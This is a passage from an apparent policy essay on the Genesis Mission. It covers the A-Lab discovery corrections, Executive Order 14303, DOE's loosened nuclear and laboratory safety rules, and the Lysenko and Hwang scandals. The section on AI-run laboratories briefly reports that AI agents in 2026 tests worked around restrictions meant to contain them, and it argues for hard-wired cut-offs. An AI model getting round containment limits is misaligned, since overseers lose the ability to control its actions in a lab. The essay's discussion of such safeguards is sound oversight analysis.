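The A-Lab had no government quota for discoveries, so the case cannot show that state pressure causes errors, but it does show what could go wrong with a goal like the Genesis Mission's, which is to double scientific productivity. An official counting new compounds at the end of 2023 would have recorded 41. The corrected figure is 36, and Leeman and colleagues argue that the A-Lab made no new materials. An agency may report the first figure and fund the next phase before a correction arrives.

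Leeman and colleagues also warn that if people have to analyse every sample, a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one. A manager who has to double output would be tempted to cut the human analysis. The temptation is greater when a government has staked its prestige on the results, as South Korea's government did with the work of the stem-cell researcher Hwang Woo-suk.

As with China's breakthrough quota, a stricter rule about what counts as a discovery would change the incentive. If DOE counted a material only after a second method had confirmed it, and applied that rule to every laboratory it funds, careful laboratories would not lose out to less careful ones. The programme would report fewer discoveries, but a larger share of them would be real.

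### The government's answer: Executive Order 14303

The Trump administration already had a general policy on reproducibility when it launched the Genesis Mission. On 23 May 2025, the President signed Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which argues that a "reproducibility crisis" and the misuse of science by federal agencies have damaged public trust. It sets nine standards for federal science, including that research be reproducible, transparent and open about error, and that scientists accept negative results and be sceptical of their own findings.

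The order's most concrete provision requires agencies to publish the data and models, including source code, behind scientific information that is likely to have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private-sector decisions. Agencies have to do this only as far as is practicable, and there are exceptions for national security and confidential business information.

OSTP (2025) followed in June with guidance that defines reproducibility as the ability of independent researchers to test a hypothesis "through multiple methods" and get consistent results. This demanding definition fits the A-Lab case well because the lab relied on X-ray diffraction to identify its products, and the corrected paper says that X-rays alone could not conclusively identify four of them. AERA's *OSTP Issues Guidance for Implementing “Gold Standard Science” Executive Order* adds that the guidance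 encourages agencies to fund replication studies and applies to outside research as well as the agencies' own.

Enforcing these standards before the A-Lab paper came out would have helped. But the disclosure rule might not have applied, because a paper on new powders does not obviously affect an important policy or business decision. Contractors run most of DOE's laboratories, and the order tells agencies to hold contractors to its rules only "to the extent practicable". For work related to national security, the head of each agency decides whether the order applies, so the Secretary of Energy could exempt national-security parts of the Genesis Mission.

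The main objection to the order concerns who enforces it. Each agency head must choose a "senior appointee", either a presidential appointee or a non-career executive, to oversee how alleged violations are handled. The appointee can order corrections to scientific information and refer staff for possible discipline. The appointee may consult scientists when setting up the process but does not have to. Barbati-Dajches, a critic quoted by the American Institute of Physics, said that scientific integrity policies were created mainly to prevent political influence, and that guidance from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had not emphasised this purpose.

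OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, has defended the arrangement as democratic, arguing that the public's representatives should help "direct and coordinate the taxpayer-supported research enterprise in the national interest". That is a good argument for letting elected governments choose what to fund, but a much weaker one for letting their appointees decide whether a result is correct, which depends on evidence that most of them are not trained to judge. The order tells agencies to protect staff who hold dissenting scientific views, but the same appointee would oversee complaints that an agency had failed to do so.

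DOE also has a conflict of interest, because the Secretary who runs the Genesis Mission would choose the official who handles complaints about its science. That official might still act fairly, and political leaders sometimes want to expose bad research, especially if a previous administration paid for it, but they have less reason to expose a failure in their own programme.

Executive Order 14303 does not mention AI. The OSTP guidance does, but the passage that CDO Magazine quotes treats AI as a way to check research, suggesting that agencies explore automated tools for validating protocols, measuring uncertainty and detecting bias in peer review. Such tools could help, but the A-Lab's software was also supposed to check results, and people had to find its mistakes.

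It is unclear whether any agency has used the order to test AI-generated findings. According to CITI Program, a research-ethics training provider, agencies had to submit their first plans by August 2025 and must report every September from 2026. AIP found that the plans generally built on existing work. HHS (2026) lists the Genesis order among the documents that have informed its approach to the nine standards. That links the two policies in writing, but a better sign of progress would be an agency paying an independent laboratory to repeat an AI system's results and publishing the outcome.

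## Safety rules at the US Department of Energy under presidential deadlines

The Genesis Mission relies on DOE's existing safety rules to prevent accidents, and DOE has recently rewritten many of them. It changed one set so that private companies could start new nuclear reactors by President Trump's deadline of 4 July 2026. In August 2026 it changed the set that governs the national laboratories where much of the Mission's work takes place.

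The reactor programme is relevant because DOE, which also carries out the Genesis Mission, ran it under a presidential order with a deadline. People, rather than AI, design and operate the reactors, and the worst accident at one would be far more serious than a fire in a robot chemistry laboratory.

### The Reactor Pilot Program

Congress separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation in 1974. The independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has overseen commercial reactors since 1975, but DOE kept the power to regulate its own reactors, which were mostly for research and weapons work. A company in a hurry could therefore avoid the NRC, at least for a test reactor, if DOE agreed to oversee the reactor.

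Trump signed Executive Order 14301 on 23 May 2025, directing DOE to create a Reactor Pilot Program for companies with first-of-a-kind designs (Nuclear News, 2026). The goal was for three reactors to reach criticality, the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, by the country's 250th birthday on 4 July 2026.

The order required the Secretary to "approve at least three reactors", although the date was only a goal. The President set this minimum before DOE reviewed the designs. The Genesis order is milder, since DOE only has to "seek to" demonstrate its Platform on time.

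The presidential deadline gave DOE just over 13 months. Research reactors usually take at least two years to build once construction starts, according to Kathryn Huff, a former head of DOE's nuclear energy office, quoted in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (Brumfiel, 2026).

In June 2025, DOE officials told company executives that the programme would offer them faster approval but no money. One DOE lawyer said the job was to make sure government was "no longer a barrier". Officials also said that safety staff, mostly at Idaho National Laboratory, would rewrite the department's internal directives, known as orders. Unlike federal regulations, orders can be changed without public notice or comment.

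DOE gave the new orders to the companies but did not publish them. The public learned of them on 28 January 2026, when NPR, the US public radio network, reported that it had obtained more than a dozen. In late February, in reply to a Freedom of Information Act request, DOE told NPR that the orders were now online. DOE said it had shared early copies as part of an "iterative effort" to speed up reviews, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026). But the copies NPR had seen in January were marked "Approved", and nothing in them indicated that they were drafts.

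### What changed in the rules

The new orders were about 750 pages shorter than the old ones, a cut of roughly two-thirds. A shorter rule can be just as strict if the missing pages were repetition. However, Brumfiel found several changes to what a company actually has to do:

| Subject | Earlier orders | New orders |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactive discharges into public sewers | "prohibited", with limited exceptions | "should be avoided" |
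| Radiation doses | As far below the legal limit as reasonably achievable | Within the legal limit |
| Protecting water from radioactive discharges | "best available technology" | No such requirement |
| Critical safety systems | A named engineer responsible for each | No such requirement |
| Site security | Seven directives, over 500 pages | One order of 23 pages |

The principle about doses, known as ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"), had been in use for decades. Without it, a company could build thinner shielding or give workers longer shifts, as long as nobody exceeded the dose limit. DOE seems to have started removing ALARA from the orders by August 2025, but Wright did not formally approve ending it until January 2026. The new orders also raised the dose a worker can receive before DOE must open an accident investigation.

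DOE loosened other checks more openly. In January it proposed dropping parts of the safety regulations that protect contractors' employees at its sites, including some standards for welding and respiratory protection, according to AIHA's *DOE Proposes Changes to Worker Health, Safety Regulations* (2026). In February, the department's *DOE NEPA Implementing Procedures (February 2026)* (2026) added a categorical exclusion for advanced reactors, from siting to decommissioning, which means these projects normally need no detailed environmental study.

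DOE kept some safeguards. Its nuclear energy office wrote its own incident-reporting order, *Office of Nuclear Energy Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (2025). Another of the office's orders calls for investigators to look for the underlying causes of accidents and near misses.

### Four reactors by the deadline

Around 30 DOE experts and about a dozen on loan from the NRC reviewed 11 designs from 10 companies. Each company also had a "Concierge Team" to speed up its application, whose members reported directly to Energy Secretary Wright. Brumfiel notes that senior officials could have used this arrangement to pressure reviewers, but does not report that anyone did. In February, Wright publicly promised that "multiple nuclear reactors" would be critical before 4 July, so a reviewer who found a serious fault in June would have had to make him break that promise.

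DOE beat its goal of bringing three advanced reactors to criticality by the deadline. On 6 July, Patel (2026) reported in *Aalo Atomics' Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* that Aalo's reactor in Idaho was the fourth DOE-authorised advanced reactor to reach criticality in time. The result was impressive and countered experts' doubts that the new rules would help DOE meet the goal.

It is much weaker evidence about safety. Even if one start-up in ten led to a serious problem, which would be a terrible record, four in a row would go smoothly about 66% of the time (0.9^4). The order also set no minimum power, and a reactor can be critical while producing almost no heat. Aalo called its machine a Critical Test Reactor, which suggests it was meant to show a chain reaction rather than generate electricity. A very low-power test is relatively safe because little radioactive waste and heat build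 up in the fuel, but for the same reason it reveals little about how the design would behave at full power.

Josh Freed of Third Way, a think tank that wants a large expansion of nuclear energy, nevertheless wrote in Nuclear News that the goal "wouldn't really be a milestone".

### Were the old rules too slow?

DOE argues that it can expedite reviews "while maintaining safety and security standards", and it has some outside support. Huff thinks companies have often applied ALARA more strictly than "reasonable" implies, and that the principle is worth reconsidering. Small test reactors also may not need every rule DOE wrote for larger or more dangerous facilities.

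Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of the industry, described the changes as "a wrecking ball". People who accept that some rules needed to change offered more useful criticism. Christopher Hanson, who chaired the NRC until Trump fired him in 2025, doubted that the cuts would even simplify reviews, because detailed rules had told contractors how to comply. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, worried that a company following the looser wording on sewers could break the Clean Water Act, which DOE had no power to change. Huff called the new environmental rules "very clearly a loosening" and said the public should have had a chance to discuss them.

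The secrecy is the hardest part to defend. DOE could have published the orders when it gave them to the companies, and outside experts might have caught problems like the one Campbell described when they commented.

A regulator separate from the department promoting the reactors can also speed up reviews. In June 2026 the NRC renewed the licences of two reactors at the Hatch plant in Georgia after a review of less than 12 months, while earlier renewals of the same kind had averaged about two and a half years. Renewing a licence for a familiar plant is easier than judging a new design, so this only partly answers DOE's complaint.

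### Using DOE's results to get a commercial licence

On 22 October 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) released a rule that could bring DOE's safety judgements into commercial licensing. *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy* allows a company to cite an earlier authorisation by DOE or the Department of War as evidence that a design's safety features work. The company must explain how that authorisation meets NRC requirements and address any changes to the design, site, hazards or safety assumptions.

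This makes sense because data from a reactor that has run can be better evidence than a calculation. But DOE's approval of a reactor is a different kind of evidence from the test data, and it is only as reliable as the review behind it.

To reassure critics, the NRC wrote, "Nothing in this rule allows the NRC to forego an independent review" (quoted in Wilkinson, 2026, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*). After objections to the draft, it also added a subsection confirming that safety standards would not change. Beyond Nuclear and NIRS (2026), two groups opposed to nuclear power, had argued that the proposal sped up licensing by changing the standard itself.

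This assurance is hard to reconcile with the President's instructions. Under Executive Order 14300, which Trump signed on the same day as the reactor order, the NRC should look only at risks arising from the new commercial use and should not revisit those DOE has already addressed. The two agencies adopted a similar approach in October 2025, as Camacho (2025) reported in *Nuclear regulator signs on to streamlined reactor licensing*. If NRC staff follow this approach closely, the only real review of some risks will be the one DOE did under a deadline.

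They may not have time to do much more. NRC Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency was losing its "very senior, most experienced folks", and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs. The NRC is also revising dozens of other rules at once. In July it proposed removing ALARA too, though unlike DOE it asked for public comment first. A September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked whether the agency had properly assessed the combined effect of these changes.

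### Project Velocity and the national laboratories

The reactor orders do not apply to ordinary chemistry or biology laboratories, but DOE's next round of changes does. DOE began this round as Project Velocity, reviewing roughly 80 internal orders to speed up nuclear weapons work, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE reviewing orders under "Project Velocity" to accelerate nuclear enterprise work* (2026). It released the first results on 13 August 2026 under a new name, the Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative.

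According to two members of Congress, DOE revised 46 directives and cancelled four. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) gives a total of about 58, of which 34 were in the laboratory's contract. DOE released the new directives eight days before the Genesis Platform's demonstration was due, but did not present the two as connected.

DOE's official reasoning, given in *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), was that scientists should spend less time on outdated and duplicate requirements. DOE cited more than thirty years of advice from Congress, GAO and the National Academies, along with the President's "Gold Standard Science" policy. That policy is rather loosely related, because it covers testing and reporting research results, which a laboratory can do well under strict accident rules.

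Laboratory leaders had already told Wright that constructing or buying a building could cost them 60% more than it would cost a business across the street, Fox News reported. Wright thought extra rules were wise at sites that handle plutonium, but not at laboratories doing environmental or energy research. That distinction is sensible, because it would be wasteful to make a battery laboratory follow every rule for a weapons plant.

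A report of an incident at one laboratory can prevent an accident at another. The Department of Energy (DOE) collects these reports through its Occurrence Reporting and Processing System (ORPS). DOE's *ORPS Fiscal Years 2022-2025 In Review* (2026) describes the system as a foundational tool for alerting leaders to significant events and learning from them across the department. The system was based on DOE Order 232.2A, *Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (2017), which covered events that could harm workers, the public or the environment. Berkeley Lab, home of the A-Lab, used the order's criteria to decide which incidents to report.

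On 18 August, five days after the announcement, DOE dropped Order 232.2A from its contract for Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, along with an order on safety and health reporting and another that gave staff a formal way to dispute technical safety decisions. The contract's list of directives includes no new version of any of the three. It still includes the orders on accident investigations and employees' concerns, and a revised order on independent oversight. Fermilab's contract alone does not show that DOE dropped the three orders everywhere.

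DOE also kept a programme for sharing lessons. *DOE Corporate Operating Experience Program* (2026) requires contractors to add a lesson to a shared database if it is relevant to other sites and could help them avoid an incident, improve performance or save money. Headquarters must still analyse "occurrence reports". But contractors can share only the lessons they recognise, so they may leave out some events that a fixed list would require them to report even if nobody had yet noticed their importance.

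Worker safety is more firmly protected because its main rules are federal regulations, which DOE cannot cancel through an internal directive. DOE therefore had to publish its January proposal on welding and respirators.

### The request for an investigation

On 20 November, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that write DOE's budget, asked DOE's acting inspector general to evaluate the changes. Their letter contains allegations and questions, not findings (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

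They allege that DOE has weakened critical safety protections, ended standard reporting of incidents and injuries, and removed formal ways of settling disputes. Fermilab's contract gives some support to the claims about reporting and disputes. It is unproven whether laboratories are now less safe, and it may remain so for some time because serious accidents are rare and a drop in reports could mean either fewer incidents or less reporting.

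The letter also asks whether the contractors that run the laboratories had undue influence or drafted any of the new wording. DOE has said that it worked with "laboratory leaders", so contractors evidently had some say. Consulting them is reasonable up to a point, because they know which rules waste time, but they also save money when DOE removes a rule.

DOE's claim that it has kept "rigorous safety and security standards" needs evidence too. Murray and Kaptur ask what risk analysis the department did before changing the directives, which DOE could answer most simply by publishing that analysis. They requested a briefing within 30 days on the scope and timing of an evaluation. An inspector general can investigate and recommend changes, but cannot restore a cancelled directive.

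### Accident risk when AI runs the laboratory

Automation can make a laboratory safer. Robots can handle toxic powders so that people do not inhale them, and they do not tire during overnight work. But when nobody is there to step in, an AI system that plans experiments has to recognise a dangerous one before it starts.

*LabSafety Bench*, which Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, tests whether AI models can do this. It has 765 multiple-choice questions based on US workplace safety rules, and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios with 3,128 open-ended questions. Some of these require the model to identify the hazards in a scenario, and others require it to predict what would happen if someone took a particular unsafe step.

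The researchers tested 19 models. OpenAI's GPT-4o got over 86% of the text-based multiple-choice questions right, but no model scored above 70% at identifying hazards in the scenarios. The difference matters because a real experiment doesn't present the right answer in a list of options, as a multiple-choice question does.

These scores are old for this field. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and models have improved so much at scientific work since then that the best may well pass 70% now. Even a perfect score would only show that a model can recognize hazards from a written description. In a working laboratory, it would also have to notice a failed sensor or a wrong label, and then stop.

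The AI would also have to respect its limits. During tests in 2026, AI agents from several companies worked around restrictions meant to contain them, so a laboratory should not rely on the AI to obey a limit. A cut-off switch wired into a furnace will work whatever the software does, as long as the software cannot change the switch's setting. The approved limits in Liu and colleagues' dye experiment were weaker because a researcher could edit them directly.

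Existing standards cover parts of an autonomous laboratory. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and IEC 61010 covers the electrical safety of laboratory equipment. US workplace rules require laboratories that use hazardous chemicals to have a written plan for protecting staff. None of these was written for software that designs the next experiment, and no widely accepted standard yet seems to specify when such software must stop for human input. DOE's review of robotic laboratories, due in July, was an obvious opportunity to start developing one.

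Good incident reporting would help fill this gap. Autonomous laboratories are new, so engineers have few accidents to learn from, and a near miss in Berkeley could be the only warning that engineers in Tennessee get. The machines already log most of what they do. DOE could require every autonomous laboratory it funds to report each emergency stop and blocked command in a common format. This would cost little and would not depend on a busy contractor deciding that the event was worth sharing.

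## Two state-backed scientists whose results went unchecked: Lysenko and Hwang

The Genesis Mission is only a year old, so nobody knows how long its mistakes will take to correct, but we know how long correction took in two older cases. Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist, promised bigger harvests and kept official support for almost 35 years after specialists first asked for proper tests. Hwang Woo-suk, a South Korean veterinarian, announced in 2004 that he had cloned human stem cells, and his university exposed the work as false in under two years.

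### Vernalisation and what Lysenko claimed for it

Winter wheat needs weeks of cold before it will flower. Farmers normally sow it in autumn so that the winter provides the cold, but a hard frost can kill the young plants. Vernalisation avoids this risk by chilling the seed before sowing. Farmers soak the seed until it begins to sprout, keep it cold for some weeks and sow it in spring, and the wheat ripens that summer.

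The effect is real, but Lysenko did not discover it. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) traces it to earlier researchers in the United States, Russia and Germany, who had not found that it raised yields. Lysenko claimed that it would raise them greatly. He also came to believe, contrary to what geneticists already knew, that the treatment changed a plant's heredity and could permanently turn winter wheat into spring wheat.

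Roll-Hansen (2013) argues that Lysenko's career could not have started without his small but genuine contributions to plant physiology. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant scientist, valued vernalisation as a laboratory tool because it could make plants from different climates flower at the same time, which allowed breeders to cross them. The officials who backed Lysenko in 1930 were therefore backing a young man who had a real result and made a very large claim based on it.

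### Questionnaires in place of trials

In November 1929, four specialists in plant breeding and physiology called vernalisation promising but advised comprehensive testing before farms adopted it. In the standard test, a research station sows treated and untreated seed of the same variety in neighbouring plots, repeats this over several years and regions, and weighs both harvests.

Lysenko relied largely on questionnaires that collective farms filled in. A farm that vernalised its seed often had no untreated plot for comparison, so a good harvest might have been due to good rain. Farm managers also knew which answer their superiors wanted, so every farm had a reason to exaggerate. Collecting more questionnaires could not solve either problem.

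Petr Konstantinov, a plant breeder, did properly compare wheat yields with and without vernalisation. Huxley's *Revelations in Science*, a popular online article, reports that he found a gain of about 4 kilograms per hectare. Ordinary yields were 700 to 800 kilograms, so vernalisation added roughly half a percent and required a lot of work with wet seed.

The government had ordered farms to start using vernalisation in 1931 without waiting for such results, and the area under treated seed grew quickly. Stalin's forced collectivisation of farming had caused a crisis, and officials wanted remedies that fitted the timetable of the first Five-Year Plan. Lysenko offered new crop varieties in two or three years, compared with the geneticists' four or five, and soon reported success.

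Officials promoted Lysenko as well as accepting his promises. *The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1* (deJong-Lambert and Krementsov, 2017) introduces research by Lukas Joos, who found that the Soviet newspapers historians have often credited with Lysenko's early fame were repeating the views of the Ukrainian agriculture ministry, which had its own motives for favouring Lysenko. The same volume describes two earlier Russian promoters, the Demchinskys, who had less luck with patrons than Lysenko did and whose similar cure for food shortages was never adopted.

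About 6 million people died in the famine of 1932–33. The Soviet agriculture minister then told Vavilov to give Lysenko full assistance, and Vavilov did so in good faith. By 1935 Lysenko's seed treatment, vernalisation, had proved extremely laborious and sometimes harmful, because treated seed germinated less well. Lysenko blamed enemies and made a new promise.

He did this repeatedly. The cytologist Vladimir Aleksandrov, who later helped organise scientists against him, lists the schemes in a memoir (Aleksandrov, 1993). They include summer planting of potatoes in the south, winter wheat sown into unploughed stubble in Siberia, and trees planted in tight clusters. When one failed, Lysenko drew the leadership's attention to the next. A deadline offered little protection, because by the time it arrived officials were already waiting for the next scheme.

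Roll-Hansen also blames a doctrine called the "practice criterion of truth", which made economic and social success the basic test of a theory. That would be a demanding test for a bomb or a bridge, but here politicians judged the success, and over a short period, so a theory could pass because a minister liked the harvest reports.

### The removal of critics

Lysenko's opponents argued with him openly in the 1930s. At a week-long meeting in December 1936, leading geneticists and plant breeders criticised his theories and experiments in detail. Vavilov was more hesitant in public. According to Roll-Hansen, Vavilov hoped proper experiments would eventually convince even the political leadership.

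The police were already removing people who might have run those experiments. In 1936–38 the authorities shot 12 of the 52 full members of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences on false charges, including the president who had taken over after Vavilov lost the post in 1935. Lysenko became president in 1938. A year later he and his ally Isaak Prezent complained to the prime minister that Vavilov's public remarks were anti-Soviet. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died of starvation in prison in early 1943. Lysenko took over Vavilov's Institute of Genetics.

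Many victims of the purges died for reasons unrelated to Lysenko. But the arrests would probably still have discouraged scientists from publishing awkward trial results, even if they did not know exactly why each person had been arrested.

After the war, geneticists seemed close to recovering. They asked British and American colleagues to open a "second front" against Lysenko, and the foreign criticism impressed Soviet officials. The Cold War then made these foreign ties a liability. In April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, head of the Communist Party's science section, criticised Lysenko for suppressing other approaches. According to *Lysenkoism in Biology*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, Lysenko complained to Stalin and offered to resign, and Zhdanov then had to apologise.

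Lysenko also promised Stalin that he would breed a wheat yielding 15,000 kilograms per hectare, about twenty times the usual harvest, from 200 grams of branching wheat seed that Stalin had given him in late 1946. Earlier attempts to grow branching wheat commercially had failed. The country had just been through another famine, in which about 2 million people died.

The Academy of Agricultural Sciences met from 31 July to 7 August 1948, with about 700 people present. Stalin had edited Lysenko's opening report. Eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics or the freedom to study it. In his closing speech, Lysenko announced that the Party's Central Committee had examined and approved his report, which made genetics officially false. Three of the eight recanted at once, and others followed. Joseph Rapoport, who studied how chemicals cause mutations, refused. The Party expelled him, and he could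 not return to science for about ten years.

On 23 August the higher education minister ordered universities to dismiss everyone who had actively opposed Lysenko's biology. They dismissed 127 teachers that autumn, including 66 professors, and several thousand people eventually lost their jobs, rank or leadership posts. Officials withdrew and destroyed textbooks. They also destroyed laboratory stocks of mutant organisms, so geneticists no longer had the material to repeat old experiments.

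Party ideologists planned a similar meeting for physics, to condemn relativity and quantum theory. Borinskaya and colleagues conclude that only the military importance of nuclear research prevented it. The government needed a working atomic bomb, which a false theory would not have produced. But a false theory of wheat could survive for years because a bad harvest has many possible causes.

### The slow correction and the 1965 inspection

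Lysenko's position weakened well before he fell. In 1952 Stalin allowed a botanical journal to print criticism of him. In 1955 more than 300 scientists signed a letter to the Party leadership asking it to end his control of biology. The signatories included both physicists who later won the Nobel Prize and heads of the nuclear and space programmes, whom the government could not easily replace. Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy but stayed on as an adviser to Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor.

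Physicists also gave geneticists somewhere to work when several physics institutes of the Academy of Sciences set up genetics laboratories in 1956–57. This was a correction of sorts, but it depended on help from scientists with a stronger patron, which few people could count on.

Aleksandrov's experience shows how an ordinary scientific disagreement had to go through the Party. In December 1955 Aleksandr Oparin, who had led the Academy's biologists since 1948, called his encyclopaedia article on cells unacceptable, partly because it supported the chromosome theory of heredity. Aleksandrov appealed to the Central Committee's science department and won. An editor then quietly rewrote eight passages so that they presented evidence for the theory as mere suggestion. Aleksandrov protested again, and the article appeared in 1957.

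Lysenko lost his political protection when Khrushchev was removed from power in October 1964. Early in 1965 the Academy of Sciences sent a commission to inspect his experimental farm at Gorki Leninskie, near Moscow. One of the farm's best-known projects crossed its dairy cows with bulls of the Jersey breed, which gives unusually rich milk. Lysenko claimed that the descendants would keep giving rich milk even after farms bred them back to ordinary cattle. According to genetics, the milk should become less rich, because each such cross halves the Jersey share of a calf's inheritance.

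The inspectors found from the herd's records that the farm had culled weaker animals and fed the others generously, so its butterfat figures were a poor test of Lysenko's theory of breeding. Milk yields per cow had also fallen during the project. Other farms had used bulls from the herd, which would have passed on any loss in yield to those farms' animals.

The checks required no new science. A competent inspector could have asked for the same records ten years earlier, but nobody who wanted to see them had the authority to demand them.

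Even then the correction was incomplete. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the 1948 meeting, was president of the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978. A tacit ban on criticising Lysenko lasted until the mid-1980s, and the authorities prosecuted or drove abroad people who investigated the affair. In 2014 a Russian state cultural programme supported a book that praised Lysenko for saving the country from famine.

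### Did Lysenko ruin Soviet harvests?

Historians agree about the damage Lysenkoism did to biology, but much less about the damage it did to harvests. Young (1978) reports in *Getting Started on Lysenkoism* that no genetics textbook appeared between 1938 and the early 1960s, and that generations of medical students learned no genetics.

Aleksandrov described the material losses Lysenko caused as incalculable. He quoted a senior agricultural scientist who said in 1989 that not one of Lysenko's methods had lasted on a single hectare. He also counted indirect losses, such as the disappearance of valuable crop varieties and the disruption of the network of stations that bred and tested seed. Valery Soyfer's *Lysenko and the Tragedy of Soviet Science* (1994) is similarly critical.

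The biologists Richard Lewontin and Richard Levins, whose work Young summarises, looked at wheat yields and found no clear sign that Lysenko had reduced them. They were Marxists and wanted an explanation that went beyond Stalin's abuse of power, but they did not excuse Lysenko. They reported an estimate that cluster planting alone had wasted a billion roubles.

The older standard histories are less helpful on this point. Roll-Hansen calls David Joravsky's *The Lysenko Affair* (1970) the classic Cold War account. According to Young, it and Loren Graham's chapter on Soviet genetics reached similar conclusions, and both are mainly about what happens when politics and ideology enter science.

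One explanation for the wheat figures is that good breeders ignored Lysenko while pretending to follow him. Pavel Luk'ianenko, a former student of Vavilov, bred a high-yielding, rust-resistant wheat using genetic methods and credited it to Lysenko's school at the 1948 meeting. Soyfer's book gives him a single paragraph, but Mark Tauger, in deJong-Lambert and Krementsov's volume, takes Luk'ianenko's career as evidence that the campaign against genetics was less complete than historians had thought.

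Lysenko probably harmed Soviet farming a great deal by wasting labour and by delaying or preventing better crop varieties. But the famines had larger causes, above all collectivisation and the seizure of grain. National yield figures can't separate his effect from those of weather, fertiliser and farm policy, which is also why his failures didn't show up in them at the time.

### Hwang's stem cells and South Korea's support for them

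Hwang worked in a democracy, on a problem that many foreign laboratories were also trying to solve. Embryonic stem cells can grow into any tissue in the body, and in principle cloning could produce ones that match a patient. A scientist would replace the nucleus of a donated egg with one from the patient's skin cells, grow an early embryo and take stem cells from it. The patient's body should then be less likely to reject tissue grown from those cells.

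In February 2004 Hwang's team at Seoul National University reported in *Science* that it had made the first stem cell line from a cloned human embryo, called NT-1. In May 2005 it reported 11 more, matched to sick and disabled patients. The second paper mattered more for medicine because it suggested the method worked fairly reliably.

The South Korean government backed Hwang before anyone had repeated his work. In 2005 the science ministry created the title "Supreme Scientist" for him, with funding of 3 billion won a year, or about $3 million. The New York Times' *Researcher Faked Evidence of Human Cloning, Koreans Report* (2006) describes a postage stamp that celebrated his promise to make paralysed people walk. President Roh Moo-hyun attended the opening of a stem cell centre for Hwang to lead. The president's science adviser, Park Ky-young, co-authored the 2004 paper.

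Park's role was a direct promoter-regulator conflict. The president relied on her for scientific advice, and her own name was on the result that most needed independent advice. Even acting in good faith, an adviser in that position would find it hard to ask whether the cells existed.

### The ethics review of egg donation

Hwang's research needed a large supply of human eggs. Donors take hormones and have minor surgery, which carries some medical risk, so an ethics board has to be sure that they are volunteers. In May 2004 *Nature* reported that a doctoral student on Hwang's team and another female researcher had donated eggs. Junior scientists depend on the head of their laboratory for their careers, so they may find it hard to refuse.

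Hwang denied knowing about it. The university's investigators later found that he had gone to the hospital with the student. Eight current and former lab members also told them that his team had circulated a consent form for egg donation in May 2003 and collected signatures from female technicians. Bioethics Today's *Hwang Woo-suk Fabrication* reproduces these findings.

An ethics board at Hanyang University was responsible for reviewing and approving the research plan. *Review of the Oscillation of Research Regulations for Bioethics* reports that critics questioned whether it had done so properly, and blamed a system that left ethics to the conscience of researchers. As with He Jiankui's edited embryos, the paperwork existed, but nobody with authority checked it against the actual research.

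Better oversight of the eggs might also have exposed problems with the science. Hwang's 2005 paper reported using 185 eggs, and that low number was part of the claimed breakthrough. Laboratory records showed at least 273, according to *Patterns of globalized reproduction*. An ethics board that counted eggs would have noticed the difference without knowing anything about cloning.

### A television programme, a website and a university panel

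In 2005 a former member of Hwang's laboratory took his doubts to PD Notebook, an investigative programme on the South Korean television network MBC. The programme broadcast its report on the eggs on 22 November. Hwang was a national hero, and people protested outside the network and advertisers withdrew. This public pressure helped discourage the reporting, so the government did not need to censor it.

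In early December, young scientists began using BRIC, a website for Korean biologists, to examine the 2005 paper. They posted pairs of photographs that were supposed to show different cell lines but were the same picture. Others found suspicious similarities in the DNA data. They could compare the photographs because *Science* had published them, much as the A-Lab's critics later worked from published X-ray patterns. Many posted anonymously, which protected people whose professors might have admired Hwang.

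On 15 December one of Hwang's co-authors, the hospital director Roh Sung-il, told Korean media that key parts of the paper were false. Bioethics Today's *Seoul National University* quotes the Reuters report but raises the question of why he spoke up only then. Seoul National University had already opened an inquiry. Its interim report came eight days after Roh's statement, and Hwang resigned.

McCook reports in *Hwang faked results, says panel* that the panel found only two of the 11 cell lines existed when the team submitted its paper. Contamination had reportedly destroyed four in January, the team had not confirmed three others as stem cells, and the last two had no records. The two that existed came from ordinary fertilised eggs at Roh's hospital, not from clones. To fake a DNA match, the team had split one patient's cells between two tubes and labelled one tube as the stem cells.

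The panel's final report of 10 January 2006 also discredited the 2004 result. Many scientists had hoped it would survive, according to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Korean Created No Human Stem Cells*. The DNA of NT-1 did not match that of its supposed donor, and the panel thought the line had probably come from an egg that began dividing without fertilisation or cloning. Photographs in the 2004 paper actually showed stem cells from Roh's hospital. *Science* retracted both papers.

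The panel confirmed that Hwang had cloned a dog, Snuppy. Like Lysenko, he had real ability in one area, and his supporters took it as a reason to trust him in another.

### Why one correction took decades and the other took months

The five questions for comparing state programmes give quite different answers for these two men:

| | Lysenko | Hwang |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the date? | The Five-Year Plan demanded quick results, and Lysenko promised them | No fixed official deadline, but honours and money came early |
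| Who reviewed the work? | Party officials and, from 1938, an academy that Lysenko ran | An ethics board, journal referees and eventually his university |
| Could they stop it? | The Party could, but supported him | The ethics board and the university could |
| Could outsiders see and repeat it? | They could test some methods, but not inspect his farm | They could see the published data, but not the cells |
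| How long did correction take? | November 1929 to October 1964, about 35 years | May 2004 to January 2006, about 20 months |

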